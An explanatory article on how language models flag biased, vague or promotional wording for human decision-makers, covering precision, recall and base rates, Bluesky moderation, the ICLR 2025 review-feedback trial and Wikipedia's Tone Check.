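# Language models that flag tone and compliance problems, and the people who make the final decision

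## How the work is divided between model and person

The language model marks wording that looks biased, vague, unprofessional or contrary to a rule, and a person then decides what to do about it. Academic conferences have tried this with peer reviews, and Wikipedia has tried it with new edits. Employers, advertisers and public agencies have their own versions.

The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reproduces a passage about the Algerian city of Douéra that includes this line: "With its coastal charm and convenient location, Douera captivates both residents and visitors alike." Suppose a new contributor types this line into a Wikipedia article, and a model built to detect promotional wording flags it. The contributor might cut the sentence down to the fact that Douéra lies near Algiers, or keep it because the article quotes a tourist brochure in order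 to discuss it. Either response could be sensible, and the right choice depends on more than the wording.

A *flag* is a mark a model puts on a text or a rating to show that a person should look at it. The *final decision* is the act that takes effect, such as publishing a page, setting a rating, rejecting an applicant or cancelling a grant, and it belongs to a person with the authority to do otherwise. A *dismissal* is that person's choice to leave flagged text unchanged.

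Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the system picks a *threshold*, the lowest score that triggers a flag. On the social network Bluesky, a commercial classifier scores each image, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. In the version of the rules that Bluesky published in 2024, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026). Not every model provides a score. When Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the model returned a single verdict for each tweet, so there was no threshold to adjust.

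*Precision* is the share of the model's flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of real problems that get a flag. A flag on text with no real problem is a *false positive*. The *base rate* is the share of all texts that have the problem, so it depends on the texts, not on the model.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall. To estimate precision, someone re-reads a sample of flagged texts. To estimate recall, someone has to read a random sample of all texts, including those that weren't flagged, so an organisation that checks only its own flags can't tell how many problems it misses. Singh and colleagues estimated both for Bluesky. They agreed with 83.7% of 1,000 labelled posts, a sample that gave about equal weight to nine kinds of label. Then they read 1,000 posts drawn at random and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky had labelled only 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%. With so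 few unsafe posts, this figure is rough (a standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 41%), but even the top of that range is far below the precision.

### Who sees the flag

The lightest arrangement is an *advisory flag*, which goes to the writer, who may ignore it without giving a reason. Wikipedia's Tone Check is an example. *Define Tone Check card/hint copy and calls to action* (ppelberg, 2025), a design ticket on the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, records the wording of the card that the writer sees. The card is titled "Revise tone?" and reads, "Other users often revise this kind of wording, saying the tone is unbalanced." It has one button to revise and one to decline. A writer who changes nothing sees the card again before publishing and can decline it again. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Tone Check* task describes the aim as prompting people about wording that volunteers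 would agree is not neutral, which would spare experienced volunteers some of the work. Unflagged text goes ahead as it would without a model, though on Wikipedia other editors may still notice it later.

The system can instead send flagged text to a second person, such as an editor, a moderator, or someone in human resources, who may overrule the flag. The writer may never learn that the text was flagged. Depending on the design, unflagged text may go through unread or wait in a slower queue.

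*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) proposes a way to divide this work on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where users can suggest changes to each other's posts. A model estimates the probability that reviewers would reject a suggested edit, and every edit at or above a threshold goes to a human reviewer. At a threshold of 0.10, one version of the model catches 99.3% of the edits that reviewers would reject, but it sends them 96.4% of all edits, which saves almost no work. The paper treats thresholds between 0.40 and 0.60 as the practical range. Any threshold in that range leaves some bad edits without prompt review, and the site has to decide how many it can tolerate.

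*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a hate speech system that allows a post, flags it automatically, or sends it to a person. The system uses the pair of thresholds that sends the fewest posts to people while allowing no more than 5% of hateful posts and automatically flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. The limit on hateful posts is stricter because the paper treats letting hate through as the worse error. For an awkward phrase in a staff appraisal, a false flag could easily be the worse error.

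*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that language models can be inconsistent in their final verdicts but good at identifying the problem passage and the relevant rule. If that is right, there is a reason beyond caution to involve a second person, and it is most useful to give that reviewer the passage and the rule and leave the verdict open.

The strictest arrangement is a *hold*, a flag that stops publication of a text until a person clears it. The writer finds out because the text is not published, but normally cannot clear it alone; an editor or compliance officer has to do so. Unflagged text goes through without this step.

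Hospital ordering systems offer a close parallel, distinguishing a "soft stop", which a doctor can get past, from a "hard stop". A Yale team quoted by TechTarget defines a hard stop as an alert that blocks the action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a doctor who must first consult a pharmacist or a specialist.

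A design between the advisory flag and the hold lets the writer overrule the flag but requires an explanation. *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol*, which describes a trial of an alert system in primary care, calls such alerts "mandatory" and reports that mandatory alerts which interrupt the user work better than the alternatives but cause more disruption. Sources use the term "soft stop" differently. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* a soft stop usually needs only an acknowledgement, whereas in *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* it needs a reason. The name of a design is therefore a poor guide to how it works, and it is better to ask who can release the text and what they must do to release it.

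A wrong flag does more harm in a stricter arrangement. A writer can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds, but a wrong flag routed to a second person takes up that person's time, and a hold delays a text that had nothing wrong with it. Precision that is acceptable for advice may therefore be too low for a hold.

### Ten thousand drafts

When a problem is uncommon, flags will be less precise than the quality of the model suggests. Suppose 500 of 10,000 drafts have a real problem, and the model catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then flags 400 drafts correctly and 950 wrongly, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 30%.

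If 5,000 of the 10,000 drafts have the problem, the same model produces 4,000 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, so its precision is about 89%.

Real base rates can also be far lower than 5%. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 for Tonneau and colleagues, who estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The last column below shows the same imaginary model's results at that base rate.

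| Of 10,000 drafts | 5,000 have the problem | 500 have the problem | 29 have the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 4,000 | 400 | 23 |
| Wrong flags | 500 | 950 | 997 |
| Missed problems | 1,000 | 100 | 6 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% | 2% |

The general formula is short. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of sound drafts that the model wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

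When *b* is small, 1 − *b* is close to 1 and wrong flags outnumber right ones. Better recall hardly helps. Catching all 500 problem drafts instead of 400 would raise precision only from 30% to 34%. To reach 90% precision with recall still at 80%, *f* would have to fall from 10% to just under 0.5%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* similarly argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

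Police in Wales had the same problem at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. Their facial-recognition software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for people of interest, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. Of those flags, 2,297 (93%) were wrong, even though the software wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The imaginary model correctly classifies 8,950 of the 10,000 drafts in the middle column, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 89.5% accurate, even though a model that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

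Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it removes some correct flags along with the wrong ones. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which the detectors they tested had both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Some of the errors were tweets that quoted or mentioned hateful language without expressing it. GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and a newer one might do better, but the base rate would be the same.

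Flags with low precision can still be useful. The same study found that about half of all hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. If 29 of 10,000 tweets were hateful, a person could read the 320 highest-scoring tweets and expect to find 14 or 15 of the hateful ones. Most of the 320 would be harmless, but reading them is much less work than reading all 10,000. The study therefore recommends using detectors to order a reviewer's queue and advises against letting them act alone.

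### What the reviewer adds

In the earlier example of 500 problem drafts and 1,350 flags, a reviewer who accepts 90% of the right flags and 30% of the wrong ones would make 360 good changes and 285 bad ones. About 56% of the changes would be improvements, compared with 30% if every flag were accepted. The review helps, but it still leaves 285 drafts with changes they didn't need.

However, the reviewer also dismisses 40 correct flags. Together with the 100 problem drafts that the model missed, this means 140 of the original 500 go out unchanged. Training or more time might help the reviewer catch some of the 40, but more careful review would not help with the 100, because no reviewer sees them.

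An organisation can find problem drafts that the model missed by lowering the threshold, improving the model or having someone read a random sample of unflagged text. Sampling is slow. About one in 87 of the 8,650 unflagged drafts has a problem, so a person who read 500 of them would find perhaps six. Sampling is therefore more useful for learning that the model misses problems than for fixing them.

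On Bluesky, human moderators apply labels such as "rude" and "intolerant", and they mostly review posts that users report or that otherwise come to their attention. Of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, Singh and colleagues put 10 in the categories that Bluesky labels automatically. Bluesky had caught 6 of those and none of the other 17. In a separate test on images, the researchers found 36 unsafe posts that the automatic system had missed. For 22 of them, the classifier had detected some sign of a problem, but the score was below the threshold. The other 14 scored high only on categories that Bluesky's rules did not use, so a lower threshold would not have caught them.

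The reviewer's 90% and 30% can also vary. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experimenters have studied it in people who review a model's recommendations. Here it would mainly raise the 30%, the share of wrong flags that the reviewer accepts. If that share rose to 60%, the number of bad changes would double to 570.

*Alert fatigue*, a decline in attention to flags after many have been wrong or trivial, has the opposite effect. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how hospital staff who have learned to ignore pointless alerts also ignore critical ones. A reviewer who has found seven in ten flags to be mistakes could easily develop alert fatigue, which would lower the 90% figure.

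*Nominal review* is a human sign-off in which the person does not examine the case. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because an automated process produced a low score. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) asks for active involvement that is "not just a token gesture", though what satisfies the law is a separate question.

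Nominal review is hard to spot from totals. The careful reviewer above accepts 645 of 1,350 flags, or about 48%. Someone who accepted 48% of flags at random, without reading them, would also make about 645 changes, but only about 191 would be good and 454 bad. To tell the two reviewers apart, somebody has to re-read a sample of their decisions.

### Whose judgement is the standard

These calculations are all based on the assumption that 500 drafts really had a problem. That is a safe assumption for some rules, such as one requiring an advert to carry a fixed warning, because the warning is either there or it isn't. But people disagree about tone, and asking them is the only way to establish that a sentence is rude or promotional.

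The usual practice is to have several people label each text and keep the majority's answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) explains that this assumes each text has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. The paper cites research against this assumption, including work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as more people gave ratings, which noise alone would not explain.

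People who rate tone tend to agree only modestly. Researchers measure their agreement on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects scores of 0.5 for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, 0.25 for tweets rated on a four-point scale of toxicity, and 0.38 among researchers, even though they already knew the definition of hate speech.

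The Bluesky audit shows the same pattern. The annotators agreed with all 111 "porn" labels they checked but with only 51% of the "rude" ones. Missing context probably explains part of that gap. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and the annotators read them without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen. But the annotators also disagreed with each other about where rudeness begins, so context is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

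When a benchmark keeps only the majority label for each comment, its accuracy scores leave out disagreement among the people who did the labeling. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) gives the example of a comment that three people label "not hateful" and two label "hateful". A model that answers "not hateful" gets full marks, though two of the five people think it is wrong, and no single answer could match more than three of the labels. The survey also describes a method that adds the disagreement back in, which lowers the measured performance.

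The choice of labellers also matters. *Modeling subjectivity* reports that African American and LGBTQ raters rated comments in one large dataset as more toxic than a control group did. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes detectors that were trained on one group's labels and performed poorly on texts labelled by other groups. It also covers a study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to call a text toxic.

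The effect on the 10,000 drafts could be large. Suppose a second panel reads the 950 wrong flags and decides that 250 of them were right. Precision would rise from 30% to 48%, even though the model and its flags hadn't changed. Some of the reviewer's 285 bad changes may also be reclassified as good. Recall would change too, but nobody could know whether it would rise or fall until the second panel had also read the unflagged drafts.

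Some labels are simply wrong, because people misread texts or click the wrong button. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method for separating such errors from real differences of interpretation, and for testing whether a labelling task behaves as though it had one shared answer. Annotators can also disagree more about borderline texts, where a reviewer's judgement matters most. Tonneau and colleagues found that their annotators agreed most about the most extreme hate speech and only moderately at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive text.

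Tone Check's model learned from wording that editors across several Wikipedias had commonly revised as unbalanced. The discussion under ppelberg's ticket notes that the model therefore does not test a sentence against any Wikipedia's neutrality policy. One developer asked that Tone Check's card present the flag as an inference from other users' past judgements, which Wikipedia as an institution does not endorse. The card therefore refers to what "other users often revise" and does not say that the sentence breaks a rule.

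## Vague comments in peer review: the ICLR 2025 trial

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a leading machine learning conference. About four researchers review each submitted paper. A reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks questions and gives scores. The authors respond in a written rebuttal, and then the reviewers and more senior researchers called area chairs decide which papers to accept. *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Zou) reports that submissions rose by 47% in 2024 and by 61% in 2025. This growth has made the quality of reviews uneven. Authors often complain of comments such as "not novel" that don't identify the earlier work.

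For ICLR 2025, Zou's team built the Review Feedback Agent, a chain of language models that picks out weak comments in a review and privately suggests improvements to the reviewer, who makes the final decision about the wording. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the trial. Every model in the chain was the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Current models are much stronger, so the trial is better evidence of how reviewers respond to flags than of how accurate flags can now be.

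### How the agent worked

The agent was meant to flag vague comments, points that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to Meta's family of language models. The agent replied that the paper seemed to have results for Llama 2-7B in one of its tables, and asked whether these answered the question. The reviewer changed the comment to "How is the performance on Llama3 with the alpaca dataset?", which that table did not answer.

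The team wrote a standard for judging vague comments. Reviewers should identify the relevant place in the paper, state the problem, explain why it matters, and give examples of what is wrong and what would fix it. Questions only have to be clear. A reviewer who says a paper lacks novelty should name the earlier work it resembles.

The team used instructions, such as a warning not to nitpick, and examples to show the agent which comments to flag and which to leave alone. It had no numerical threshold to adjust. In one example, the agent should flag a comment that a paper's novelty "is limited considering the ICLR standards". Another example comment doubts a paper's novelty because the algorithm seems to combine two named techniques. The team listed feedback on that comment among the items to delete, presumably because the reviewer had already given a reason.

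Unprofessional remarks are no easier to define. The team's examples include a plain insult ("you are clearly not fit to be in research") but also a reviewer's statement that a method "will NEVER work well in high dimensions". That reviewer gave a technical reason and cited four papers, and the only objection in the suggested feedback is to the absolute wording. *TADDLE* (2026), which describes a system for finding defects in reviews written by language models, defines unprofessional remarks mainly as hostile language, such as "laughably small", with no academic criticism behind it. The remark about high dimensions would probably not count as unprofessional under that definition.

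The agent waited an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, so that the reviewer could correct small mistakes. It then read the paper and the written parts of the review, but not the scores. Two copies of the model separately drafted lists of weak comments with feedback on each, so that the feedback would be more varied. A third copy merged the lists and kept the better version wherever they overlapped. A fourth, the critic, checked quotations and factual claims against the paper and removed feedback that was wrong, petty or only praise. A fifth paired each remaining piece of feedback with the reviewer's comment it addressed.

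Language models then ran four "reliability tests" on the feedback, and the agent could post it only if it passed them all. The feedback had to be addressed to the reviewer rather than the paper's authors, add something to the original comment, follow the right format, and do more than praise the reviewer. If it failed, the whole chain ran again, and after a second failure the agent posted nothing. One run took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

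None of these tests checks whether the flagged comment was vague. The drafting models and the critic made that judgement, all working from the same instructions. The tests also let some weak feedback through. In one example that Thakkar and colleagues print, a reviewer asks how standard two assumptions are and requests more justification, such as other papers that build on similar assumptions. The feedback calls this "an excellent question" and advises the reviewer to ask for other works that rely on similar assumptions, which the reviewer had just done.

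The agent could not edit a review, and it gave feedback only once, on the first version. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback. Zou promised in advance that the feedback would play no part in decisions about acceptance. It could still affect those decisions indirectly if a reviewer revised the review, because area chairs and authors read the revised version.

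### What the random assignment shows

Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. It selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, half in the second and all in the third. This put 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

The agent posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It found nothing worth flagging in 2,692, and its feedback on another 829 failed the reliability tests. These 3,521 reviews make up nearly 16% of those selected. Thakkar and colleagues put the figure at less than 8%, which is their share of all reviews in the trial.

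Reviewers updated 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, or 26.6%. In the control group they updated 2,103, or 9.4%. Tiny edits, such as corrected typos, did not count as updates. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because the 26.6% leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, most of which the agent had judged good. If reviewers updated these as often as control reviews, the rate for the whole feedback group was about 24%, and the gap was 14 to 15 percentage points instead of 17.

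That is still a large effect, though some of it may not be due to the content of the feedback. Reviewers learned of the feedback by email, and the control group got no message. An email that only invited reviewers to reread their reviews might also have prompted some updates. A third group that received such an email would have shown how many updates the reminder alone produced.

The team also measured the length of the reviews and of the discussion that followed. The figures for rebuttals and replies are average word counts.

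| | Control group | Feedback group | Received feedback, did not update | Received feedback, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7.0 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 80.3 |
| Authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| Reviewer's reply to the rebuttal | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

The trial randomly assigned reviews to a control group or a feedback group. With more than 22,000 reviews in each, the two groups should have had nearly the same mix of careful and careless reviewers, so the feedback is the most likely cause of a clear difference between them. Being selected for feedback therefore added about 14 words to the average review.

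The last two columns are different because reviewers sorted themselves into them. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update their reviews, and Thakkar and colleagues suggest that they may already have been more organised and engaged. They might have written longer replies even without the agent.

Reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving feedback added 80 words on average, but they might have added most of those words without it. The control group added an average of 7 words per review, although only 9.4% of its reviews were updated. If control reviewers who did not update added about 2 words, as their counterparts in the feedback group did, those who updated must have added about 54 words each without any feedback. On this rough calculation, the agent mainly led more people to revise and had less effect on how much each of them wrote.

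When a review was in the feedback group, authors' rebuttals were 48 words (about 6%) longer and reviewers' replies were 6 words longer. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign that both sides were more engaged and satisfied. But word counts don't measure satisfaction, and longer rebuttals are also more work for authors.

The researchers suggest that clearer reviews gave authors more to respond to. But the table shows that authors wrote 840 words to reviewers who had received feedback and changed nothing, 33 more than in the control group. Those reviews had not become clearer, so this number does not fit the explanation very well. Perhaps reviews with something to flag already contained more criticism, or perhaps authors who wrote a long answer to one revised review also wrote more to the other reviewers of the same paper.

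The feedback had little effect on scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group. During the rebuttal period, the figures were 31.7% and 30.6%. Changes in average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, call this consistent with the agent's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against a paper. However, the result does not rule out an effect. With roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, a standard 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 3.3, and a rise that large would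 matter to many authors.

### Were the revised reviews better?

Two AI researchers compared the first and revised versions of 100 reviews without being told which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

The team took these 100 reviews only from those that had received three or four suggestions and whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so they were not typical. Zou and Thakkar leave out this condition when they write that feedback "improved review quality in 89% of the cases". Nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback did not change, so they could not have improved.

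Length may also have influenced the judges. The revised reviews in the trial were usually longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite a study by Goldberg and colleagues in which a review's length strongly biased people's ratings of its quality.

A comparison with revised reviews from the control group would have helped, since reviewers who revise without prompting presumably improve their reviews too. A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much this could matter. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) asked PhD students to rewrite 50 reviews of papers on language technology. Two students worked from the conference's ordinary guidelines, and two others also had labels that marked lazy comments, such as an unsupported claim that the results are unsurprising.

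Judges found the rewrites with labels more constructive than the original reviews in 85% of comparisons, and more constructive than the rewrites that used only the guidelines in 70%, with 5% ties. Part of the improvement over the originals therefore seems to come from rewriting alone. The labels still helped, but each group had two students, so differences between the students could account for some of the result. Because people made the labels, the experiment suggests that correct flags are useful to a reviewer but does not show how often a model's flags are correct.

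### What adoption measures

Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, and take this as a sign that many reviewers found the feedback helpful.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 also counted the adopted suggestions, by comparing the two versions of each updated review and judging whether the reviewer had clearly used each suggestion. The team tested this method on 222 suggestions that it had labelled by hand. The model's judgment differed from the labeller's on 15 of them, and in 13 of those cases the model counted an adoption where the labeller had not. After rechecking the 15, the team decided that the labeller had been wrong about 10. The total is therefore probably about right, though rechecking only the disagreements cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the labeller both made.

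One of the paper's examples shows that a reviewer may adopt a suggestion with little thought. The reviewer had written that a submission tested its method on too few visual tasks. The agent suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both word for word after the original comment, which stayed unchanged. The paper presents this case as an adoption, although under the counting instructions a suggestion is not adopted if the original comment is unchanged.

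Zou had promised that the agent would not write reviews, but here the authors received, under a reviewer's name, two questions that a language model had written. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that another leading conference, Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), banned language models from every part of review writing in 2025. Reviewers who ignored the ban risked having their own submissions rejected.

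Even a perfect count of adoptions would not give the agent's precision. Reviewers adopted about 17.5% of all suggestions. An agent with 90% precision, meaning that 900 of its 1,000 suggestions were on comments that really were weak, would reach this rate if reviewers adopted 170 of the good suggestions and 5 of the bad ones. An agent with 50% precision would reach the same rate if reviewers adopted 125 of its 500 good suggestions and 50 of its 500 bad ones.

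Adoption also seems to have depended heavily on whether a reviewer reopened the review at all. Reviewers who updated their reviews adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received, and everyone else adopted none. Thakkar and colleagues sorted the feedback into five topics and found adoption rates between 14% and 18%, with no significant differences. They conclude that reviewers found all the topics about equally useful. But the rates would also be similar if most reviewers first decided whether they had time to revise and only then looked at the individual suggestions.

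Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the agent's feedback, and 11 of those who had not revised their reviews gave a reason. Some said the suggestions were redundant or concerned only wording. One said the agent had misread which action the review was asking for. Another wrote, "It might be because of laziness," which has no bearing on whether the flag was correct.

The 51 respondents were volunteers, and 57% of them said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so they were probably more interested in the feedback than most reviewers. Even so, they rated its relevance only a little above neutral, at an average of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings of whether it was useful, actionable or constructive did not differ significantly from neutral. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they needed the advice less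 or were less willing to take it.

One of these reviewers shared the email containing the agent's feedback. In one comment, the reviewer had objected that the authors tested their method mainly on a single, unpopular family of models, which made it difficult to compare with other methods. The reviewer also named a better family to use. This comment seems to meet the team's standard for specificity, but the agent flagged it. The agent called the suggestion helpful and advised the reviewer to ask the authors why they had chosen their model. Following this advice would have made the review longer without solving any obvious problem.

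### How well models find weak comments

The trial did not measure how many of the agent's flags were right or how many weak comments it missed. The team developed the prompts on 50 reviews from the previous year's conference, chosen because they seemed poor, and revised them until the feedback on all 50 was good. Because the set contained no sound reviews, it can show whether the agent gives sensible feedback on weak reviews, but not how often it would flag sound ones unnecessarily. The prompts did include examples of good comments to leave alone, but the agent could see those examples as it worked, so they didn't test whether it would leave other good comments alone.

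The trial also provides very little evidence about two of the three targets, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, because nearly all the feedback concerned vague comments. The agent rarely pointed out a misunderstanding because the team had told it to do so only when it was certain, and to quote the passage that proved the point. Thakkar and colleagues sorted the feedback into five topics, none of which was about unprofessional remarks, so the adoption figures are of almost no use to a conference that wants to reduce rudeness.

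Measuring accuracy requires comparing a model's flags with human labels. Purkayastha and colleagues did this for lazy comments, which overlap a good deal with vague ones. They had GPT-4 pick out possibly lazy passages from the weaknesses sections of 684 reviews. Three annotators then read 100 of these passages and agreed that 74 might be lazy. That gives GPT-4, which is now several generations old, a precision of 74%.

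Purkayastha and colleagues also report a recall of 100%, but this figure is uninformative because they sampled only from passages that GPT-4 had already picked out.

Their annotators found it fairly easy to recognise a comment with nothing wrong, but much harder to say what was wrong with a bad one. When two annotators used the existing guidelines to sort passages into types of lazy thinking, their agreement was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect. Better definitions raised this to 0.38, and worked examples raised it to 0.52 on a new set of passages. A separate group went through the same rounds, and its agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.48. The guidelines therefore caused some of the initial disagreement, and a conference could reduce it by writing better ones before buying a better model.

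Purkayastha and colleagues tested small models that are now outdated. Without examples, the models were right about whether a passage was lazy between 44% and 70% of the time, scored by exact match. Always choosing the more common answer would have been right 51% of the time. After training on the labelled passages, the best model reached 91% on one set of 50.

About half the passages in that set were lazy, but the share in ordinary reviews could be much lower. If only one comment in ten were lazy, and the best model missed lazy comments and wrongly flagged others equally often, about 53% of the comments it flagged would be lazy.

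A yes-or-no label also hides differences of degree. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) scores comments on a graded scale, based on whether the reviewer states an action and, separately, whether the authors would know how to carry it out. "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper" scores 3 because the action is explicit but vague. "It is not clear if this trend holds across different model architectures" scores 2 because the action is implied and vague. Many authors would probably find the lower-scoring comment easier to act on, since they could test another architecture. Anyone setting a threshold on this scale would have to decide whether to flag comments like that one.

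Points that the paper already answers should be easier to label, because people can check them against the paper. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students check 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR papers. The students judged that the papers already answered 26.4% of the questions, and that 15.2% of the criticisms were false or relied on something false. But the students often disagreed at first, with a median agreement of 0.49 across their groups.

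Ryu and colleagues then gave the same task to eight language models and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall. The best, GPT-5, scored 0.48, which is what a model with 48% precision and 48% recall would score. The worst scored 0.38. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Ryu and colleagues chose not to use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Newer models may do considerably better.

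The models scored lowest on criticisms that gave no supporting reason, with none above 0.24 and two at zero. Ryu and colleagues found that such criticisms often express a value judgement, so a model may misread them or judge them differently from a person. This gives some support to the agent's practice of asking reviewers to be more specific. A supporting reason gives the authors something to answer and makes the criticism easier to check.

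Breaking an argument into its premises also helped. When GPT-5 judged each premise separately, including unstated ones, its F1 on criticisms with supporting reasons rose from 0.22 to 0.48.

If the reviews in the trial were like these, about a quarter of the questions asked for something that was already in the paper. The agent rarely pointed this out, and it probably missed most of these questions, even though they should have been the easiest of its targets to verify. The team had good reason to accept low recall here, because a reviewer who is wrongly told to reread the paper may ignore the rest of the message.

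*PremiseCheck* (2026), which uses Ryu and colleagues' labels, contains one such false alarm. A reviewer had complained that the first section of a paper did not cite CLIP, a well-known model that links images and text. The paper's authors agreed and added the citation, but the checking model gave the reviewer's claim only a 4% chance of being true. This was probably because the paper cited CLIP in Section 4 and the model, which read the paper as a whole, could not identify which section a citation appeared in. At ICLR, a reviewer could have dismissed a flag like this in a few seconds.

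Reviewers would find the feedback harder to dismiss if area chairs saw it too. *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review* (2026) proposes sharing such feedback with both. This is meant to improve reviews without much extra work, but it would also turn private advice into a record of the reviewer's apparent faults. An area chair might reasonably want that record to find the worst reviews. The ICLR agent would have been little use for this, because it posted feedback on 84% of the reviews selected for it, too many to single out the worst. By comparison, authors at a 2023 conference on language technology reported 12.9% of reviews as poor. The number of flags on each review, which ranged from 1 to 17, might be a better guide, but only if most of the flags were right.

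## Promotional wording on Wikipedia: Tone Check

Wikipedia's Tone Check, the earlier example of an advisory flag, appears while the writer is still working, whereas the ICLR agent emailed its suggestions after a reviewer had finished writing. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, built Tone Check for newcomers, who often don't realise that an encyclopedia article shouldn't praise its subject. Wikipedians call such praise "peacock" wording, and the tool was originally named Peacock Check.

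### From the sentence to the card

Tone Check uses BERT, a small language model that classifies text, according to *Edit check/Tone Check*, Wikipedia's page on the tool. BERT is far smaller than the chatbots that researchers have tested on the same neutrality policy. When someone adds a passage, the editing software sends the model the language, the old text and the new text. The model returns whether the tone needs attention, along with a probability. In an example from the Wikimedia Foundation's *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal* (2025), a progress log, the model flagged the new text "this is a great example of work" with a probability of 0.882.

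The input in that example did not include the article's title, but the team planned to test whether adding it would help. The same words can be puffery in one article and a fair description in another, and without the title the model has little information to tell which.

If the probability reaches the threshold, the card appears and the newcomer either revises the passage or declines. The Wikimedia Foundation designed the card to disappear once the new wording passes and to return if it doesn't. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the team changed the card to make the model's uncertainty clearer after volunteers pointed out cases the tool might handle badly.

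Once the newcomer publishes the edit, any other editor can revert it, restoring the earlier text. Two people may therefore decide what happens to a flagged passage. The newcomer knows what the passage was meant to say but may not know the policy, while an experienced editor knows the policy but has many other edits to check. The Wikimedia Foundation also uses public tags so volunteers can find edits that triggered the check.

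### How volunteers tested the model

Before the tool reached newcomers, Wikimedia Foundation staff reviewed the model and found no need to change it, according to the Foundation's *Adjust Tone Check model (v1) based on internal review* (2025). The staff then asked experienced editors whether they agreed with the model's output.

The team wanted to start with languages in which the model was precise enough for people to trust the card, newcomers often wrote promotional text, and labelled examples were easy to get. The team chose English, French, Japanese, Spanish and Portuguese, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Determine language support for Tone Check (v1)* (2025).

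The Wikimedia Foundation's *Invite volunteers to review Peacock language model (v1)* explains that the team wanted at least three reviewers for each language, and preferably five or more. Reviewers saw what an edit had changed and answered yes or no. The volunteers who compared this format with a spreadsheet preferred it, though one pointed out that a yes or no wouldn't identify the offending words. The team planned to add a box where reviewers could explain their answers.

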